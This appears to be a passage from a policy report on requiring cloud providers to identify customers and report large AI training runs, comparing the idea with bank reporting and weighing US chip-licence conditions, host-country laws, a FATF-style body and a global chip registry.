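Claims that a duty to report customers will drive them away are opinions and predictions. There seems to be no measurement of how many customers have left a cloud provider for this reason. Earlier predictions give reason to doubt that there will be an exodus. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, ITIF predicted that US cloud companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. The CLOUD Act caused another backlash in 2018. Yet American companies still dominated the market in 2024. They may have grown more slowly than they would have otherwise, but most customers who disliked American surveillance evidently stayed.

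Frontier developers may behave differently, since they are unusually secretive and can move a great deal of computing with one contract. The best-documented case of them moving work because of regulation followed the 2022 ban on chip exports to China, when Chinese companies rented the chips abroad. It shows that large developers will relocate when a government blocks them, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a reporting duty that lets them continue.

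The assumption that most customers would stay is therefore fairly plausible for companies with nothing to hide, but doubtful for developers that fear a report will lead to a ban. Those developers may be the ones officials most want to know about.

### The record of bank reporting

Banks file two main kinds of report with the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN. A suspicious activity report describes a transaction that may involve a crime. A currency transaction report records any customer's cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. Training reports would be more like currency transaction reports, because they would also depend on size and mostly concern legal activity.

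In fiscal year 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports. Egan and Heim cite a 2024 federal budget that provided for 350 FinCEN staff, which works out to about 13,000 suspicious activity reports per employee. Nobody could read them all, so investigators mostly use the database to look up names they already have.

Estimates of how much law enforcement uses bank reports depend on the question asked. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, 72 percent said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found in 2018 that a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Both findings can be true, because many investigators can find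 the database useful while most individual reports go unused. The 4 percent is also an underestimate of use, because an investigator can rely on a report without contacting the bank.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. In GAO's review of eleven banks, complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took up about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. This is consistent with Voci's warning that identity checks would burden small cloud providers most.

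Two problems with bank reporting would probably recur in the cloud. Bank customers began dividing large cash payments into amounts below $10,000 to avoid being reported, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Cloud customers could do the same by dividing a training run among providers. Penalties can also lead companies to report too much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers would have to treat every foreign customer's AI work as reportable, because BIS had not defined which models it meant. A clear threshold, set as a number of computing operations, would largely solve this second problem.

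The comparison with banking does not hold for the number of reports. FinCEN struggles to find the important reports among millions, whereas a high threshold for training runs would produce perhaps a few dozen a year, and officials could read each one. Critics who cite the costs of bank reporting tend to overlook this advantage.

If only the United States imposes these duties on cloud providers, a developer can avoid them by going abroad much more easily than a bank customer can avoid a bank's. A customer who moves money to another country usually finds that banks there have similar duties, because governments follow common standards and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. Voci objected that the cloud industry has no such standards and that foreign providers generally do not verify identities.

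### Acting on a report about a legal run

A report on a large cash deposit can help investigators because they can connect the deposit to a crime such as tax evasion or drug dealing. Training a large model is usually not a crime, and a report on the training would arrive before the model existed.

Suppose BIS had finalised the rule and a provider reported that a Norwegian company would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model between March and June. Commerce could send follow-up questions through the provider, ask the Norwegian government about the company, or contact the company itself and offer to test the model. Intelligence agencies could check whether the owners had links to a hostile military. If these checks raised no concerns, the training run would continue, and officials would have the company's name and the expected completion date on record.

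If Commerce did find a problem, it would still have few ways to stop the training run. The proposal's special measures required evidence of hacking and could take months, though Allison and Triolo expected that officials could use them to close the account of a customer from a country with a history of hacking. Putting the company on the Entity List would block shipments of controlled chips to it, but under BIS's 2009 opinion, renting computing power to it is not in itself an export. Commerce might do better with its power to prohibit technology transactions that threaten national security, though it would first have to make a case against the company.

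Officials would also find it hard to judge how dangerous a model was. Allison and Triolo doubted that the reports would contain enough information to tell. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that developers often discover a model's dangerous abilities only through extensive testing, or after release. They also criticised BIS for not explaining why it wanted to monitor training rather than use. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which anyone could download, without training anything.

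Monitoring use would catch some of those criminals, but it would not tell officials who was about to build a more capable model. Egan and Heim valued training reports partly because the reports would show officials which companies to talk to. This benefit is modest, and a report on a legal run can provide it even if officials have no power to stop the run. For reports to prevent dangerous training, however, a separate law would have to say which runs the government may halt.

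### BIS's capacity

In its 2024 estimate, the Department of Commerce assumed that it would receive 500 notifications a year and that two employees would spend an average of ten hours each on every one. At $102.30 an hour, it put the cost at $409,200. The arithmetic is wrong:

500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000

Handling 500 notifications would take 10,000 hours of work, or about five full-time employees. The published figure covers only 4,000 hours, or two employees, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition read it the same way. Even 500 notifications looks low, because the Commerce Department's own paperwork estimate assumes that about 930 companies would certify their identification programs every year. BSA warned that the department would have to hire many people to review certifications that mostly contained nothing new.

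Training reports alone would need far fewer staff. At the department's rate of 20 hours per report, thirty reports a year would take 600 hours, about a third of one employee's time. If each report needed 200 hours of technical and intelligence work, thirty would take 6,000 hours, the work of three employees. The harder task would be recruiting people who understand both AI training and corporate ownership.

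BIS would also have to keep those people working on the reports. GAO had already found the agency stretched by its checks on hardware exports. BIS now has to decide licence applications for data centres with large Chinese customers, and many of those applications need an answer by 17 February 2027. Staff could easily put aside reports that require no decision to work on applications with a deadline.

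BIS would also have to check that providers comply, but it planned little for this. The Center for AI Policy (2024), an advocacy group that broadly supported the rule, objected that BIS would mainly examine providers' written procedures. It proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of cases every year to show how it had treated actual customers. For training runs, BIS could ask each provider for its twenty largest foreign rentals and compare them with the reports it had filed. Without some such check, officials would not know whether a year without reports meant that no foreign company had trained a large model or that providers were ignoring the rule, as many banks ignored theirs until 1985.

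## Extending customer identification to allied and host countries

A reporting duty on American companies does not cover a cloud that a local company owns and runs. The clusters that Tencent uses in Japan and INF Tech uses in Indonesia are both run this way, so the 2024 proposal would not have required anyone to report them. Egan and Heim expected even a US-only scheme to matter worldwide, but warned that it could gradually weaken the United States' lead in computing if customers moved to foreign providers.

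The United States could narrow this gap by attaching conditions to the chips that foreign cloud providers buy, or by bargaining with host governments. Host countries could also pass their own reporting laws or agree on a common international standard.

One case can test all of these. Suppose a company in country B owns a cloud there and rents 50,000 of the chips from the earlier examples to a developer from country A. They sign the contract on 1 February, and the developer trains a model from 1 March to 29 May. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform:

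50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations per day

The run passes 10^26 operations on 27 April and ends at about 1.6 × 10^26. Neither country is under a US arms embargo, so the November 2026 rule on remote access does not apply. The only American connection is that a US company designed the chips.

### Conditions on chip licences

Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, that the United States sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since added rules about remote users to its chip controls several times, with quite different results.

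BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) created the Data Center Validated End User programme. Data centres that passed a review in advance could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme was open to data centres in countries to which exporting such chips required a licence, except those under an arms embargo.

According to the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. It also had to explain how it controlled tenants' access and how much computing its various uses required. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would review the application and consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe use and whether the applicant agreed to visits by US officials.

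An approved data centre would then report to BIS twice a year on its chips, how it was using them, and all its current customers, with a description of each customer's use. This duty had no threshold and did not depend on nationality, so the report would include the developer from country A. But BIS did not say how detailed the description had to be, so an operator might write only "AI development".

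The reports would also arrive late. The January to June report was due on 15 July, 47 days after the run in the example ends. A customer that arrived on 1 July might not appear in a report until the following January. BIS might have learned of such a customer sooner, because it also required prompt notice of any material change relating to the authorisation. A government lawyer could argue that a new tenant with 50,000 chips was such a change, at least if the operator had not listed it as a potential customer.

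In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised this programme as part of much broader controls on chips. Companies from the United States and listed close allies could apply for a status that was valid in many countries. Other companies could apply for a national version, which also required an arrangement between their government and the US government. The official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* adds that an operator seeking national status had to own its advanced computing capacity and undergo an interagency review. The cloud provider in country B could have applied, because it owns its chips.

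BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets the conditions for both versions. An approved company needed permission before a customer headquartered outside the listed countries could rent its computing to train a controlled model. A controlled model was, roughly, one with unpublished weights that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would therefore have received a request before 1 March if country A was not on the list and the operator knew how large the run would be.

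These conditions also avoided two weaknesses of the 2024 cloud proposal. They covered a company's parents and subsidiaries, so an operator could not evade them by signing the contract through another company in its group. They applied to training "in whole or in part", which would include one provider's share of a training run split among several.

Some cases were still unclear. If country A was France, which was on the list, and country B was Malaysia, which was not, the customer's headquarters would cause no problem. Approved companies could not train a controlled model outside the listed countries, but the cloud provider could argue that its customer was doing the training. A developer that planned to publish its weights might argue that its model would never be controlled. That argument would open a large gap for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their weights,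 though they would have faced other restrictions.

The diffusion rule's conditions required companies to report every six months on every advanced chip in each facility, including chips they had lost, broken or resold. The reports did not have to name customers, but BIS could demand records from the previous five years. BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

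In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. As part of the customer checks described earlier, the buyer must exclude military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List.

BIS takes the unusual step of trying to control the finished model as well as the hardware. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer weights trained on them to anyone the applicant has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. But BIS would find it very hard to detect someone copying the weights in a Chinese data centre.

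An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before shipment, but the customer checks don't require independent testing. BIS does say it will routinely confirm the applicant's statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

The applicant must list only those remote users linked to one of eight places, including Russia. If BIS put the same condition in a licence for country B, it would learn about a Russian customer but not a French or Saudi one.

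| | 2024 programme | Diffusion rule, 2025 | Sales to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote users BIS would learn about | All current customers | Mainly customers from outside the listed countries that want to train a controlled model | Intended users from eight named places |
| Timing | In the application, then every six months | Before training | In the application |
| Information on use | A description for each customer | The request to train a controlled model | No description required for each user |
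| The run in country B | 15 July, or earlier if the cloud listed the developer when it applied | Before 1 March, unless country A was on the list | Never |

BIS could combine the full customer list of 2024 with the advance permission of 2025, and apply both only to customers above a threshold. It could already do this in Malaysia and the other countries where locally owned clouds now need chip licences.

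BIS has the most influence over a cloud provider before it grants the licence, which weakens any such condition. Afterwards it can refuse further chips, but that matters much more to a growing provider than to one that has all the chips it needs. A provider that needs no licence, such as one in Norway, would never have to accept the condition, and neither would one that bought Chinese chips.

### Agreements with host governments

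The United States can also ask a host government to supervise its clouds. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus that includes Stargate UAE. They promised strong KYC checks to control access to the computing, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology.

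The governments do not appear to have published a detailed text. They have not publicly said how large a customer must be before the checks apply or which government will receive the names, so it is hard to say who checks compliance. Presumably the cloud companies check their own customers and the UAE supervises the companies, while BIS can enforce the promises through chip licences.

The licences probably matter most. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. At the speed assumed earlier for a B200, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks. Commerce does not appear to have published the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports include customers' names.

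A private company may also do some of the checking. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies made a binding agreement on security and compliance after consulting the US and UAE governments. Microsoft can see far more of G42's operations than an official in Washington can, but it would be reporting on a company it partly owns.

If country B were the UAE, the cloud provider would need approval and would have to identify the developer before giving it access. The UAE's authorities could then learn of the contract before 1 March. The US government would learn of it at the same time only if the unpublished terms or the chip licence required that it be told.

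Later agreements are vaguer about customers. In an October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls. The next month, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic AI Partnership meant to give the kingdom American technology while protecting that technology from others. The United States also signed technology agreements with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea that autumn. None of these agreements seems to include a public commitment to identify cloud customers.

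Bilateral terms are quick to negotiate and can be tailored to the host country. But a developer that wants to avoid the checks in Abu Dhabi can look for a country without an agreement, and the terms may not survive a dispute between the two governments. Secrecy adds to these weaknesses because parliaments and other countries can't see whether anyone is complying.

### National laws in host countries

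Most countries with large data centres already regulate cloud companies, AI developers or both. Their laws rarely connect the two.

| Place | Relevant law | Who must act | Would the government learn of the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, notice at 10^25 operations | Developers | Yes, if the developer will offer the model in the EU |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, safety duties at 10^26 operations | Developers | Possibly, if the model affects the Korean market or users |
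| United Kingdom | Network security regulations of 2018 | Larger cloud companies | No, they report serious security incidents |
| Singapore | Cybersecurity law, amended in 2024 | Major cloud and data centre companies | No, they report security incidents |
| Malaysia | Licensing of cloud services since 2022 | Cloud companies | Not routinely |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Mainly the government, with companies expected to cooperate | Not routinely |

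The European notice is the most useful of these. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will reach them. The run in the example passes that number on its sixth day, but the developer knows its plans much earlier. If it had settled them by 1 February, its notice would be due by 15 February, two weeks before training began. The European deadline is about as fast as the one in the 2024 American proposal, and the European threshold is ten times lower.

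However, the duty applies only to developers, and only if they put the model on the European market. A Saudi company training a model for its own government would not have to notify the Commission, even if it rented the chips in Finland. Cloud providers have no matching duty, so the Commission cannot check a developer's notice against an independent report. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who use them, but the EU did not extend this requirement to companies that rent out computing power.

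Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who wants to export or tranship advanced American AI chips from the country to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance and obtain a permit. This helps against smuggling, but it does not apply to the developer in the example, who leaves the chips in Malaysia.

India, another large host of data centres, comes closest to a general identification rule for clouds. Directions issued by its cybersecurity agency in 2022 require cloud and data centre companies to record customers' verified names and addresses, their ownership, and the dates and purpose of each rental, and to keep the records for at least five years. The purpose and ownership records go further than the identification rules BIS proposed for most accounts. But companies hand over the records only when the agency asks, so India might learn of the training run only if the agency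 had some other reason to ask.

The Indian directions also provide some evidence on whether such rules drive business away. They covered virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, and several well-known providers responded by removing their servers from India. This shows that some firms will leave even a very large country over record-keeping, but these firms sell privacy, so their reaction is weaker evidence about companies renting AI chips.

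A host country could fill the gap with a short law requiring any provider on its territory, whether American, Chinese or local, to report large training runs. If the law used the 15-day deadline from the 2024 US proposal, country B would know about the developer by 16 February. In Europe, the law would also give providers a legal basis for reporting personal data, which an American regulation cannot provide.

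Country B's government would then have to decide whether to share the report with country A, the United States or nobody, and it would need an agreement before it could send personal data routinely. It may also prefer not to pass the law. Malaysia has worked hard to attract data centres to Johor, and if the duty applied only in Malaysia, the next project could go to Thailand instead. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the United States to wait for its allies before requiring training reports, but if every government waits for the others, none will introduce the requirement.

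### A common standard with peer review

Banks faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when criminals could move money to whichever country had the weakest checks on customers. The G7 responded in 1989 by setting up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which now has 40 recommendations on money laundering and related crimes. FATF cannot regulate banks itself, so its members write the recommendations into their own laws, and experts from other countries then examine the laws and how well they work. FATF publishes the names of countries with serious failings and can call on its members to apply extra checks to customers from the worst of them.

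The public lists give the reviews their force. FATF put the UAE on its list for increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government tightened its controls. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

Egan and Heim propose a similar body for computing. They would start with diplomacy, concentrating on Japan and on Europe, which had an estimated quarter of the world's data centres. Companies that support the idea, such as Microsoft, could help persuade governments that worry about burdening industry. Over time the participating countries would create an organisation to share information about risks and agree on standards. Egan and Heim think that the United States could ultimately enforce these standards by withholding chips,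 but that the arrangement would work best if countries joined willingly.

The small number of capable sites makes it more practical to extend customer identification to other countries. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run in 2023. The 50,000 chips in the example would need about 70 megawatts, which far fewer sites can supply. A few dozen governments could cover most of the relevant computing, compared with the more than 200 countries and territories where FATF's standards now apply.

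In the test case, the new organisation would learn nothing about the developer. The cloud provider would report to an authority in country B, as it would under a national law, and that authority could alert its counterparts in country A and the United States. National financial intelligence units share banks' reports in this way through their network, the Egmont Group. If the cloud provider failed to report, the reviewers might discover the weakness in country B's supervision years later.

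The main problem with a FATF-style organisation for computing is speed. FATF's current round of reviews is meant to take about six years. If the computing used for frontier language models kept growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, it would increase more than 15,000-fold in that time. The organisation would need to revise its threshold at least once a year and review the main host countries much more often than FATF does.

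The organisation could also put less pressure on cloud providers than is possible with banks. A bank in almost any country needs to deal with foreign banks, so extra checks are immediately costly. A cloud provider that already has its chips and rents them to a single foreign developer depends much less on providers in other countries. The organisation would have to rely on chip supplies for leverage, and the countries that control those supplies would in effect decide which listings had consequences.

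### An international registry

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a much stricter system, a global registry in which officials would track advanced chips from manufacture through each change of owner. The registry would help governments prevent training above a chosen limit. The paper draws mostly on arms control, including the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons.

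It separates three tasks. Governance means writing the rules, such as who may use how much computing. Enforcement includes advance steps, such as refusing an unlicensed customer, and penalties afterwards. Verification means using audits and inspections to check whether people have obeyed the rules. The distinction matters because people can secretly break a rule that nobody verifies, and inspectors need a clear rule to know what to look for. From what is public, the UAE commitments have this difficulty.

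A simple registry would show, probably before the cloud in country B signed the contract, that it owned 50,000 chips, but would not identify the developer. If the system also included customer records and the developer needed a licence, the responsible authority would know who the developer was by 1 March at the latest. Auditors could later compare the declared work with the cloud's usage records.

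Small errors in a registry would matter. If the registry missed 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would miss the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, enough for four clusters of 50,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than three times that number. A registry that began with new chips would leave out these older chips, though they would slowly become less useful.

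The paper suggests that experts keep the limit up to date by lowering it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. This seems sensible, but governments would be agreeing in advance to a limit that others could tighten. The paper concedes that the political will for its plan may not exist and that some of the technology is not ready. A registry of data centres and their owners would be a more modest start. The EU already has much of the necessary list, because it requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year.

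### Sovereignty, secrecy and unequal enforcement

The sovereignty objection is strongest against chip licences. Two foreign companies sign a lawful contract in country B, and a third government demands to know about it because a company in its own country designed the chips. Under the 2024 programme, American officials could also inspect the data centre. Supporters can point out that the cloud provider agreed to these terms in exchange for the chips, but its choice was not entirely free because Nvidia has few real competitors. They can also point out that countries accept foreign inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, but that treaty puts the same duties on every member, including the United States.

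A national law combined with an information-sharing agreement addresses the objection better, because country B receives the report and decides what to pass on. However, the United States would then depend on the judgement of country B's government, which may own part of the cloud provider.

Commercial secrecy is a more practical concern. A list of a Malaysian cloud's customers would be valuable to Amazon or Microsoft, and the 2024 programme would have given that list to the US government. Officials have a duty to protect such information, but it sometimes leaks. If the programme asked only about rentals large enough for a frontier training run, most of the cloud's customers would stay out of the reports.

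Cryptography may help detect training runs that a developer splits between providers. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose cloud providers in countries B and C each rent 25,000 chips to the same developer. Each would encode its customers' tax numbers, and the comparison would reveal only the number they shared. The method fails if the developer uses a different shell company for each contract. American competition law may also limit what rival providers can tell each other, although US authorities said that a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for cloud providers.

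The complaint about unequal enforcement is harder to answer, because the United States does not require its own clouds to report these runs. It also exempts American companies from some of the chip licences that their local competitors need. BIS seems to have anticipated part of this complaint in 2025, when it left approved data centres free to run finished models for customers and said that this would change only if data centres in the United States faced equivalent restrictions.

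The history of US bank rules gives other countries further reason for doubt. FATF's 2016 review found that the United States did not comply with the FATF standard on identifying company owners. Congress then created a national ownership register, which Egan and Heim expected to make shell companies less useful for hiding AI developers. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

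The United States could meet much of this objection by applying the same duty at home, as Egan and Heim proposed, and by sharing what it learned. If a French developer rented 50,000 chips in Texas, the United States would tell France, just as it would expect Malaysia to tell the United States. It would be more reluctant to tell France about an American company's training run in Norway, though allied governments would probably most want to know about such runs.
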